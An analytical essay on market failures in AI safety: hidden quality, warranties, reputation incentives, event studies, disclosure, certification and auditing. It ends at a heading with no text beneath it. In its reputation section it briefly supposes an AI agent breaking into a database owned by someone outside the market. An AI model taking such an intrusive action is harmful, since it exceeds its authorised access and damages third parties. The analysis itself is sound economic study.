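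The timing of costs also differs in software, because an AI developer pays for much of its training and testing before the first sale. In the example, a developer that has already spent 50 of its 80 on safety will keep selling at 70, because its remaining cost is only 30. But it has a strong incentive to omit the safety work from its next model. Hidden quality in AI is therefore more likely to reduce safety work than to drive out careful firms. Akerlof's assumption of a single price can hold even though AI prices vary widely, because the argument requires equal prices only among products that look equally good to the buyer, as the two hospital scribes did.

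The most obvious objection is that AI is selling well. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that more than 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week by 2025. Akerlof faced a similar objection before his paper appeared. According to the encyclopedia article *The Market for Lemons*, reviewers at one journal thought that if he were right, no goods could be traded.

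In the example with safe and unsafe systems, unsafe systems still sell after the safe sellers leave, because they are worth 40 to buyers and cost only 30. Parts of the AI market may be like this. In the medical test by Wu and colleagues, even the worst system had less potential for severe harm than doing nothing, so a doctor without access to a specialist could sensibly use it. Heavy use is evidence that buyers get something of value, but we can't tell from it whether they would have bought a safer system if they had been able to recognise one.

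Heavy use could also mean that buyers are too trusting. Akerlof's buyers know the average quality and lower their offers accordingly. If instead half of all systems are safe but buyers believe that 90% are, they pay 94 for systems worth 70 on average. Safe sellers stay in business and earn 14 a sale, but unsafe sellers earn 64, so sellers have as much to gain from cutting safety as before. If they all do so and buyers do not revise their belief, buyers go on paying 94 for systems worth 40. Sales never fall, even though no safe systems remain on the market. The outcome is worse still if an unsafe system is worth only 10, less than the 30 it costs to supply. Trusting buyers would then pay 91 for a system that informed buyers would never buy.

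Experiments suggest that people can be this trusting when nobody corrects them. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss hard reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was either consistently right or consistently wrong. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Those who did not learn it followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. The questions were chosen because people did no better than guessing on them, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. A lawyer discussing the law would presumably be harder to mislead.

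Financial incentives make people somewhat less reliant on bad AI advice. In five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. When they were paid for accuracy, people asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, but they still suspended judgement far less than people without AI. Trusting buyers can also keep bad sellers in business indefinitely. In Szech's model of patients who choose doctors based on anecdotes (*Becoming a bad doctor*, 2011), every doctor makes a profit, however bad.

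People also underuse accurate systems. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which some users hesitated to accept predictions from AI models that were substantially more accurate than humans, much as the fully informed participants did in Erlei and colleagues' experiment. This hesitation prevents useful trade, but hidden quality does not cause it, and more disclosure may not fix it. When buyers cannot see failures, the evidence points more towards overuse of unsafe systems than towards a shrinking market. This weakens the case for intervening to revive a collapsed market. But buyers who overestimate safety will not press developers to provide it, which strengthens the case for intervening to make systems safer.

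### Warranties and free trials

Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality. Brand names let disappointed buyers avoid the same seller next time, so they depend on repeat purchases. A guarantee can work even for a single sale, because it shifts the risk to the seller. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) is a standard treatment of how buyers can infer quality from the terms a seller offers.

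Suppose the safe system in the example never fails, while the unsafe one fails one buyer in ten and costs that buyer 600. The expected loss of 60 explains why the safe system is worth 100 and the unsafe one 40. A seller that promises to pay 600 for every failure can charge 100, since the buyer no longer bears any risk. A safe seller then earns 20, while an unsafe seller expects to pay 60 in claims and earns 10, no more than it would by selling honestly at 40. The warranty also solves the moral hazard, because a seller that spends 50 on safety avoids an expected 60 in claims.

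This works only if buyers notice failures and claim for them. If they claim for only half, leaving out the safety work saves 50 and adds 30 in claims, so an unsafe seller that can still charge 100 earns 40, twice as much as a safe one. Buyers would have to claim for at least five failures in six before the safety work covered its cost. Golding's *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* studies buyers who do not seek redress. A hospital could claim when an AI scribe crashes, but not when it omits something and no doctor notices. A larger payment for each proven failure could make up for those that go unnoticed, but it would also give buyers a reason to invent failures or take less care.

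Buyers may misjudge the warranty itself. *Contractual structures and consumer misperceptions* observes that many consumers do not understand or pay attention to contract terms. *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes* attributes the strong demand for extended warranties on ordinary goods to buyers' mistaken beliefs about how often products fail. People in that study who were given information about failure rates were willing to pay significantly less for the warranties. Large businesses have lawyers to read the terms, so the unlimited indemnities that some AI vendors offer them may be a better signal of quality. But an indemnity is informative only about the failures it covers, and an unlimited one is worth no more than the assets of the company that offers it.

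Free trials can reveal failures that show up quickly, but a month is too short to reveal rare ones. If a system makes a severe error once in 10,000 uses, a buyer who tries it 20 times a day for a month has a 94% chance of seeing none, compared with 99.4% for a system ten times safer. A trial may do harm when a system gives flattering advice, since the people in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the model that misled them. Developers that compete through free trials have good reason to improve speed, fluency and charm, which customers notice within the month, and much less reason to spend money preventing failures that they will probably not see.

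## When reputation keeps developers careful

Most AI developers hope that customers will renew, and a customer who discovers a hidden failure may not. The threat of losing that business can make safety worth paying for, from the developer's point of view, even when no buyer can see it in advance. Two papers from the early 1980s work out when the threat is strong enough. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, considered sellers who do not value honesty for its own sake and whose promises no court enforces. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the prices that good products would fetch if buyers could not judge quality before paying.

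On both accounts, a good product generally has to sell for more than it costs to make. A seller that only covers its costs loses nothing when its customers leave, so it will always prefer to cut quality and keep the savings. Klein and Leffler liken the extra profit to "protection money", which buyers pay so that the seller has something to lose.

### The margin that honesty requires

Let *g* be the amount a developer saves in a year by dropping its safety work, *m* the profit it makes in a year when it does the work, and *r* the yearly interest rate. The detection probability *d* is the chance, in any year, that buyers learn the developer has sold them an unsafe product.

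Suppose the developer drops the work for one year. It gains *g* at once. With probability *d* buyers find out and never return, which costs it *m* in every later year. An income of *m* a year, starting next year, is worth *m*/*r* today, because a deposit of that size would earn *m* a year in interest. The expected loss is therefore *d* × *m*/*r*. Honesty pays if this is at least *g*, or in other words if

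*m* ≥ *g* × *r* / *d*

The same condition applies to a developer that plans to keep cutting corners until it is caught. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro 1980), an earlier version of the 1983 article, finds that a chance of quality going unnoticed has the same effect as a higher interest rate. It gives safety features as an example of something buyers struggle to detect even after purchase.

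With a saving of 10 a year and an interest rate of 10%, the condition gives these figures:

| Detection probability per year | Profit needed per year | Value today of the profit at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |

Buyers may refuse to pay that much. In the earlier example, a safe system cost 80 and was worth 100 to a buyer, while an unsafe one cost 30 and was worth 40. If competition pushes the price of unsafe systems down to 30, a buyer gains 10 from one, so she will pay at most 90 for a safe system, which leaves its seller a margin of 10. Since the seller could save 50 by cutting safety, *d* must be at least 50 × 0.1 / 10, or one half. If detection is less likely than that, a price high enough to stop the seller from cutting safety makes the buyer choose the unsafe product. Klein and Leffler acknowledge this possibility, though they expect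 buyers to pay more for assurance when more of a poor product cannot replace a good one, as with medicines.

A detection probability of one half is high for rare errors. In the earlier pooling example, 1,000 buyers produced one report of a one-in-100,000 error every 16 months, so 100 buyers would produce one about every 14 years. Even if a single report were enough to convince everybody, *d* would be only about 0.07, and a saving of 10 would require a yearly profit of 14.

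Discovery may also come after a fairly predictable delay. In Shapiro's model, a delay of *n* years requires a profit of *g* × ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1). A three-year delay, like the one before the Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, raises the necessary profit on a saving of 10 from 1 to 3.3, and a ten-year delay raises it to 15.9.

Shorter contracts help only with failures that buyers notice quickly. If a customer can cancel every month and always knows by then whether the product is bad, the relevant interest rate is the monthly one, about 0.8%, and the developer needs a much smaller margin. For rare errors, the chance of discovery per month shrinks along with the interest rate, so their ratio, and therefore the margin, hardly changes.

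### Why competitors do not remove the extra profit

High margins normally attract rivals who charge less. In Shapiro's model this does not happen, because a newcomer has no record and must at first sell good products at the price of bad ones. When detection is certain, it loses *g* at the start and then earns *g* × *r* a year, which is just the interest on its initial loss. Klein and Leffler suggest that sellers also compete by spending money they cannot get back, for example on advertising or on fittings made for one shop. This money works like a deposit that the seller forfeits if it cheats. An AI developer's training costs may have a similar effect, since it cannot recover them if customers stop using the model. Data centres are weaker security because the owner can rent them to somebody else.

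But a large deposit does not deter a seller who expects never to be caught. Higher prices can also encourage cheating, because a cheat collects the higher price on everything it sells before buyers find out. Klein and Leffler calculate that, at 5% interest, some price will still keep sellers honest unless cheating lets a firm expand its output by more than 20 times. A factory could hardly expand that much, but a small software company might come closer because it can serve extra customers cheaply.

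Shapiro also shows how regulation can make reputation work better. A minimum quality standard reduces *g* by limiting how far a seller can cut quality. If the standard halves the possible saving from 10 to 5, the profit needed at a detection probability of 0.1 also falls from 10 to 5. Customers who want good products then pay less for them, but those who preferred cheap, low-quality products can no longer buy them. The standard does not reduce *g* if nobody can check whether sellers meet it.

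### When the threat is too weak

Klein and Leffler assume that buyers talk to one another freely and that all of them stop buying from a seller who cheats. Real customers may be locked into a contract or find the alternatives no better. If only half of them leave, the seller needs twice the margin to stay honest.

The loss is also smaller when buyers cannot tell whom to blame. Klein and Leffler point out that a bad product then damages every firm in the industry. If five developers share the blame equally, the guilty one bears a fifth of the loss and needs five times the margin to keep it careful. Blame is hard to place in AI because AI products have several makers. A wrong drug in a medical record could be the fault of the doctor who mumbled, the company that sold the scribe or the developer of the language model inside it, and the hospital may be unable to tell which.

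A race between developers makes future profits less certain. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance each year of losing its market to a rival, however careful it is. It will then give less weight to future profits, and the yearly profit needed to outweigh a saving of 10 rises from 1 to 3.75 even if detection is certain. With a detection probability of 0.1, it rises from 10 to 37.5. A race also increases *g*, because a developer that skips a month of tests saves time as well as the cost of the tests.

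If everybody knows when a firm will close, no margin can keep it honest in its final year, so buyers pay only for the lowest quality that year. The firm then has nothing to lose by cutting quality the year before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and Leffler note that uncertainty about the closing date can prevent this collapse. Still, a start-up that is running out of money, or a developer that expects its next model to decide who wins the race, may behave much like a firm in its final year.

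Some accidents would cost more than the developer is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 million can save $10 million by skipping a test, but doing so creates a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. Society's expected loss is $100 million, but the company's is at most $5 million because it can't lose more than its own value. So the company skips the test, and would do so even if everyone were certain to learn who had caused the accident.

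Reputation gives the least protection to people outside the market. The owner of a database that an AI agent breaks into was never going to buy the agent, and the agent's customers may be satisfied with it. Those customers might leave on principle or because they fear being next, but otherwise the developer loses few sales.

### Reasons to expect more from reputation in AI

Several features of the AI market help reputation keep developers careful. There are only a few leading developers, so customers who compare experiences have often used the same models. Klein and Leffler argue that this kind of overlap gives large firms less to gain from short-run cheating. Large firms also tend to have more future profit to lose.

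Business customers can make detection much more likely by sharing what they find. If each of 30 hospitals has a 5% chance of recognising a particular failure in a given year, and any hospital that recognises it tells the others, there is a 79% chance that all of them will know by the end of the year. The profit needed to keep a developer careful, when carelessness would save it 10, then falls from 20 to about 1.3. This assumes that hospitals do share their bad results and that their chances of noticing are independent.

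Growth also helps, because a developer that expects more business next year has more to lose. If profits grow by 5% a year, the profit needed today falls by more than half. But with both this growth and the 20% yearly risk of losing the market, the profit needed is still 3.1, compared with 1 in a stable market with neither. Klein and Leffler add that cheating is more profitable when new customers arrive who have not heard about past failures, and AI has many new users.

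Outsiders can find some of the failures that buyers miss. University researchers exposed the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model, and journalists and volunteers now keep public records of AI failures. When a developer lists its shares, investors also have a reason to look for problems. Tomei and colleagues rely heavily on this pressure from investors in their case for governing AI through markets. Researchers can use share prices to test for that pressure.

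### Share prices after recalls, crashes and pollution

A company's share price reflects what investors expect it to earn. In an *event study*, researchers take the return on a company's shares in the days around a piece of news and subtract the return they would have expected given the wider market's movements. The remainder is the *abnormal return*. If shareholders lose more than the company will pay in fines, compensation and repairs, the excess is an estimate of the damage to its reputation.

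Early evidence that reputation matters came from product recalls. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that shareholders of drug and car makers lost substantially more than the direct cost of the recalls. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little evidence of significant losses, so the result for cars is doubtful. Air crashes offer a cleaner comparison because investigators establish the cause. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mitchell and Maloney found that an airline's shares fell significantly after crashes caused by pilot error, but not after crashes for which the airline was not to blame, as one would expect if passengers and insurers penalise carelessness rather than bad luck. This penalty depends on people noticing the crash and on a public inquiry, which usually determines who was responsible.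 Many AI failures do not meet these conditions.

*Cost to firms of cooking the books* estimates that when a firm's investors learned that it had published false accounts, the loss of reputation was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties and accounted for about two thirds of the fall in the firm's value. The study measures this loss as the fall in expected cash flows once the investors, customers and suppliers on whom the firm depends demand different terms.

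Pollution mostly harms people who do not trade with the polluter, and the results look very different. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost a statistically significant amount of market value, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. They concluded that discipline comes mainly from the law, not from reputation. The data covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. The researchers measured abnormal returns over two days around the first press report of each case and compared them with the fines, which they could document for 148 events.

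In *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) reproduced this finding on the original data and then extended the analysis to more recent cases. In those cases, share prices fell by less than before, and the average reputational penalty was again too small to distinguish from zero. If investors and consumers had come to care more about the environment, one might have expected larger losses.

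An event study can only include violations that became public, so low detection cannot explain these results. Customers apparently kept buying after the news came out, so in the formula *d* was 1 but the loss of future profit was close to zero. Wehrly argues in *CEJS Fellowship Summary* that the expected total penalty for a harmful act should equal the harm it does to society, so legal penalties must contribute more where reputation contributes little. Legal penalties may do this unreliably, however. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999) could explain very little of the variation in penalties between cases, which suggests that a company would have had trouble predicting what a violation would cost it.

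Computer security is closer to AI, and the evidence there is weak for a different reason. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* examined incidents reported between 2012 and 2022. Share prices tend to swing more around such news, and the prices of different companies often move together. Standard tests that ignore this can make noise look like a real effect. After correcting for both problems, the researchers found no statistically significant abnormal return across the market. Individual companies may still have suffered badly, but a typical firm could not assume that investors would punish it for a security failure.

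### How investors have reacted to AI risks

AI failures are also harder to study because the leading companies compete so closely. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that news about one company can move the shares of its rivals and even of firms in other industries. Suppose a developer's shares fall 5% after a failure and its rivals gain 2% because investors expect customers to switch. The fall looks like 7% when measured against the rivals. If the rivals drop 3% because the failure has frightened people away from AI in general, the fall looks like only 2%.

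*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports the largest estimated loss, an average abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents, along with a three-day loss of 0.13% across the financial industry. The study shows that a large loss is possible, but it covers only five American firms, too few to show what usually happens. If four of them had lost 5% and the fifth 85%, the average loss would also have been 21%. Firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower cash flows than other firms, but this could mean either that the incidents hurt them or that badly run firms have more incidents.

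Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, studied how investors revalued American companies after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when the risks of AI suddenly became more prominent. They used a far larger group of companies but did not look at failures of the companies' AI systems. They measured how well each company managed such risks by its existing ESG rating, a score for environmental, social and governance matters. Over about two weeks, the fifth of companies with the lowest ratings had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the top fifth gained about 1%. The relationship was stronger among companies more exposed to AI, and scores for privacy and data security mattered most.

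Financial analysts changed their profit forecasts no differently for low-rated companies than for high-rated ones. However, option prices showed that investors had become more worried about a collapse in the shares of companies that managed social risks badly. Ceccarelli and Wang infer that investors demanded a higher return for holding these shares. Among companies with high exposure to AI, a portfolio that bet on low-rated ones against high-rated ones gained around 55% in 2023 and 2024. The gain fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that investors overreacted at first and the prices then recovered.

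Either way, investors were penalising companies before anything had gone wrong, so this kind of pressure can begin before a failure comes to light. But it depends on ratings that investors can already see, and a data security rating is unlikely to show how often a scribe invents a diagnosis. Ceccarelli and Wang also excluded technology companies to study firms that adopt AI, so their results apply more to a bank that uses a chatbot than to the company that built it.

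Warnings to investors may reduce the penalty for a failure. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cite a finding by Jiang and colleagues (2026) that share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Perhaps investors had allowed for the risk in advance, so the share price already reflected part of the penalty. Wang and Yen, in *Does AI bring value to firms?*, found instead that investors place a positive value on companies' disclosures of AI risks and treat them as a sign of awareness. If a company gains by disclosing a risk and loses less when it materialises, writing the warning may be cheaper than fixing the problem. Allmendinger and colleagues describe something similar in computer security, where guidance from American regulators in 2011 led companies to disclose security risks whether or not they were particularly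 exposed, and their warnings became a poorer guide to later breaches.

### What companies disclose about AI harms

Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and they can face legal action for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these warnings with the harm that AI systems have done. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk. A human coder agreed closely with the models on samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company that had provided or used the system filed reports both before and after the incident. In half of these, no such company disclosed that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing.

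Two incidents from November 2024 involving Google's parent company, Alphabet, show the difference. Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet had warned investors about. Changes to Google's search algorithms also cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, but Alphabet had not disclosed that type of risk. More widely, filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors, breakdowns and security flaws, but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation and damage to the news media.

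Disclosure is improving for some harms. The share of system failures that companies never disclosed fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For social system harms, the share was 99% before 2024 and has been 96% since. To check whether companies disclose some types of risk more often than others, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in the same year. By chance alone, companies would have disclosed 29% of social system harms beforehand, but they disclosed only 1%.

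Most of these warnings are general. When a company had already disclosed a type of risk, it usually left the passage unchanged after an incident or revised it without adding anything about that risk. Companies reported the incident itself in their filings in only 33 of the 1,901 cases, or 1.7%. They may have announced others in blog posts or recall notices, and they have no duty to describe every incident to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a misleading AI-generated image in Google Search may be too minor to matter to a company with Alphabet's revenue. This qualifies the argument that large firms have more to lose. Tesla, for which driver assistance is a central product, had disclosed the type of risk before 93% of its incidents, while Amazon had done so before only 8 of its 150.

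The figures do not measure the detection probability directly, because the databases contain only incidents that somebody noticed, usually ones the media reported, and the number that went unseen is unknown. The databases also contain more about large companies in English-speaking countries. The study covers only companies registered with the American securities regulator, so it leaves out OpenAI, which the researchers link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

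Even so, if the study is right that companies' filings report fewer than 2% of the incidents that become public, investors and customers must learn about nearly all of them in other ways. Outsiders seem to detect conspicuous failures reasonably well. The AI Incident Database's *Incident report 2026 May June July* (2026) lists 148 new entries for those three months. The hypothetical developer from earlier, whose system makes 1,000 severe errors a day, would have produced about 92,000 over the same period. Many would have done no harm, and a public database would not try to list them all. But a buyer who judged products by their entries in the database would have very little evidence about errors of this kind.

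Reputation is a weak check on social system harms because companies face too little penalty for them. Outsiders had already discovered the incidents in the study, yet companies mostly saw no reason to warn investors about harms of that type. Allmendinger and colleagues think it more likely that these harms cost the companies nothing than that the companies failed to disclose real costs, but they cannot tell which is true. For example, when criminals use AI to run scam advertisements on a platform such as Facebook, the victims bear the loss, and American law largely shields the platform from liability for what others post. In 42% of fraud incidents, companies had never disclosed that type of risk. More reporting by journalists would do little to change the platform's incentives unless customers, advertisers or courts penalized it.

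More reporting could help greatly with rare errors that harm the buyer, but outsiders often lack the records. Developers can search millions of conversations for failures, as the study of Claude did. In Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Higgins argues that companies need monitoring systems that detect problems and a culture in which employees can raise concerns early. Both would help a developer learn about its own mistakes, but they raise *d* only if buyers then find out, because the developer publishes the information, an employee speaks out or the law requires a report. A developer that finds a serious failure and keeps quiet can fix it without losing a customer, or leave it unfixed at the same low risk as before.

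## Voluntary disclosure and third-party certification

A developer that keeps quiet about failures can lose customers. If careful developers can easily prove how safe their systems are, buyers will be suspicious of those that offer no proof. Grossman's paper on warranties and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed how this suspicion can lead sellers to reveal the quality of their products even if no law requires it.

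### The unravelling argument

Suppose five developers sell AI scribes that are worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to a hospital. Each developer knows the value of its own scribe, while hospitals know the five values but not which scribe has which. A developer can prove its scribe's value for free or say nothing, but it cannot fake the proof.

If all five developers keep quiet, hospitals pay the average, 60, for any of the scribes. The developer whose scribe is worth 100 can then gain 40 by publishing its proof. The other four scribes are worth 50 on average, so the developer at 80 publishes too. That lowers the average to 40, and the developer at 60 follows. The last two scribes are worth 30 on average, so the developer at 40 also publishes, and hospitals can work out that the last scribe is worth 20. Economists call this process *unravelling*, and once it has finished, a law compelling disclosure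 would change nothing.

The process runs to the end only under these conditions:

1. Each seller knows the quality of its own product.
2. Proving that quality costs little.
3. Sellers can withhold evidence but cannot fake it.
4. Buyers know what evidence a seller has, so they notice what is missing.
5. Buyers assume the worst about anything that is missing.
6. Buyers care about the quality in question.

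Even a moderate cost of proof stops the process early. If a proof costs 15, the developer at 60 still publishes, because it keeps 45 and would get only 40 by staying silent. The developer at 40 stays silent, because it earns 30 that way and would keep only 25 if it published. Hospitals then pay 30 for either of the two worst scribes because they can't tell them apart.

Proving that a failure is rare takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that a scribe writes down the wrong dose less than once in 100,000 notes, a vendor would need to check about 300,000 notes and find no such errors. At two minutes a note, that is 10,000 hours of work. Other proofs would give away secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential, and that outsiders would need expert help to interpret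 them anyway.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) shows that sellers can also hide bad results when buyers don't know which sellers have results at all. Suppose five more developers have never tested their scribes, which are worth 60 on average. Hospitals cannot distinguish a developer that has no result from one that is withholding a bad result. The developers at 40 and 20 can now stay silent and sell at about 51. This is an argument for requiring developers to test, even if they don't have to publish the results. If every developer must have a result, buyers have reason to be suspicious of any that doesn't show it.

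### Choosing which results to show

AI developers publish many test scores, but buyers rarely know how many others the developers withheld. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking users to vote between two unnamed models' answers. The site let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

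Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If luck varies each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about 20 points too high. Nobody has faked anything, so condition 3 holds, but a buyer who sees one score cannot tell whether 26 others exist. Companies could also learn from the votes and conversations the site shared with them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of this data, while 83 models with openly available weights received about 30% in total.

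The site's operators replied that testing before release helps developers find the version users like best. That is a fair reason to test several versions, but not to hide the other scores. Singh and colleagues recommended limiting the number of private versions and forbidding developers to withdraw scores, which would restore condition 4.

Keeping test questions secret addresses a different problem, which is that developers can train their models to do well on questions they have seen. To study the effects of secrecy, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated six model providers and 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. Each provider divided its budget between research, safety and product development. Models had six kinds of capability, such as reasoning, coding and safety, and each benchmark rewarded a particular mix of them, often different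 from the mix customers needed. The researchers measured the gap between a model's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched the benchmark.

In the simulation, private test sets narrowed this gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which capabilities the withheld questions rewarded. Dave and colleagues also assumed that companies keep reporting their best result to date, so published scores never fall, and keeping the tests private did not remove selective reporting. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it cannot show how large either effect is in the real market.

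Companies differ widely in how much they reveal beyond test scores. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (2025), from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 developers on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average fell to 40 from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also changed the criteria. If buyers treated silence as bad news, other developers should have felt pressure to match IBM's openness. But the index measures only disclosure, and a secretive company may still have a safe product.

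Buyers may not be suspicious enough when a vendor withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this with a laboratory experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One participant knew a number and could reveal it truthfully or withhold it, and another had to guess it. Participants with high numbers revealed them, while those with low numbers often did not. Many guessers were not sceptical enough about the hidden numbers unless they had repeated feedback. Someone who buys an AI system once every few years, and never learns what the vendor left out, gets no such feedback.

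The unravelling argument is also weak when the failure harms someone other than the buyer. A hospital that saves money with the less accurate scribe has no reason to punish its vendor for hiding an error rate that harms only the patients. Unravelling therefore works best for qualities that buyers value and sellers can demonstrate cheaply, such as speed, and worst for rare errors and harm to third parties.

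### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant grades are a test of what disclosure can do when the evidence is easy to gather and understand. Los Angeles County began grading restaurants in 1998. An inspector scored each kitchen out of 100, and the restaurant received a card with an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities required restaurants to display the card, while others left the choice to the owner.

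Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' inspection scores rose after hygiene grading began, and that their revenue came to depend more on their hygiene. Scores also rose where displaying the grade card was voluntary, as one would expect if customers distrusted restaurants that didn't show one. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The study became a standard example of successful disclosure.

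*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined whether grading reduced illness, using more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. The health benefit found earlier disappeared. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness there was bound to fall afterwards. The same analysis showed the same apparent benefit in other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading.

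The re-analysis does not prove that the grades had no effect on health, nor does it overturn the finding that scores rose. But higher scores are weak evidence of cleaner kitchens. After the cards appeared, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest mark for an A, which suggests that inspectors were rounding up. AI benchmark scores can be inflated in the same way if developers and evaluators both prefer a pass and nobody counts the injuries. Los Angeles diners also had advantages that AI buyers lack, since public inspectors produced the scores and the cards could be understood at a glance.

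### What a certifier gains from saying little

A certifier can remove several of the obstacles to unravelling. It can test a product once on behalf of all buyers, examine secret material without publishing it, and insist on seeing bad results as well as good ones. Cihon and colleagues describe two ways a certificate can still mislead. In *symbol-substance decoupling*, a product is certified but does not meet the standard. In *means-ends decoupling*, the product meets the standard, but the standard fails to achieve its purpose, as may have happened with the hygiene grades.

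Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found a further problem that arises even if the certifier is honest. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. A single certifier can measure quality exactly and at no cost. It announces its fee and what it will publish, and sellers then decide whether to apply.

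If the certifier publishes each product's exact quality, its most profitable fee is 25. Sellers whose quality is above 50 apply, and the rest sell without a certificate for 25, their average quality. Half the sellers pay the fee, so the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller in the market.

Now suppose the certificate shows only that the certifier has tested the product. If every seller buys one, a certified product is worth 50 on average. Buyers assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, so every seller will pay almost 50 for one. The certifier earns four times as much as before, and buyers learn nothing. Sellers of the best products would like a more informative certificate, but no one offers it. If some products are worth less than nothing to buyers, the certifier does screen those out, setting the pass mark at the lowest quality anyone would buy.

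Every product in this example still sells, so the immediate loss falls on good sellers. The greater damage comes later, because sellers that can choose their quality have no reason to improve it if every product gets the same certificate. Lizzeri showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but he assumed that certifiers always report as promised. Real certifiers may compete by being lenient with their clients.

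### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from one client and expects to keep that client for ten years. At an interest rate of 10%, the contract is worth about $6 million today. If a critical report would end the contract, and a dishonest one has a 5% chance of being exposed, honesty pays only if exposure would cost the auditor more than about $120 million in other business, and a small auditor doesn't have that much to lose.

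Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, had a system with this flaw. Plants with a high potential for pollution had to submit a yearly report from a private auditor they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants, conducted with the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants, selected at random, came under new rules, and the others stayed under the old ones.

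Under the new rules, a lottery assigned an auditor to each plant, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), when the true figure was 59%. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once were more truthful under the new ones, so incompetence alone does not explain the old reports.

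Plants under the new rules also reduced their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations according to the researchers' independent measurements at the end of the experiment. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reports, made the largest cuts. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

The trial changed several rules at once, so we cannot tell from it how much random assignment would have achieved without independent pay and repeat measurements. A regulator with the power to close plants also read every report, so a voluntary certificate would presumably change a firm's behaviour less, unless customers insisted on it. Finally, few measurements of AI safety are as well defined as those of chimney emissions, where an engineer can take a reading a few weeks after the auditor and expect a similar result.

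### A certifier that lasted and one that failed

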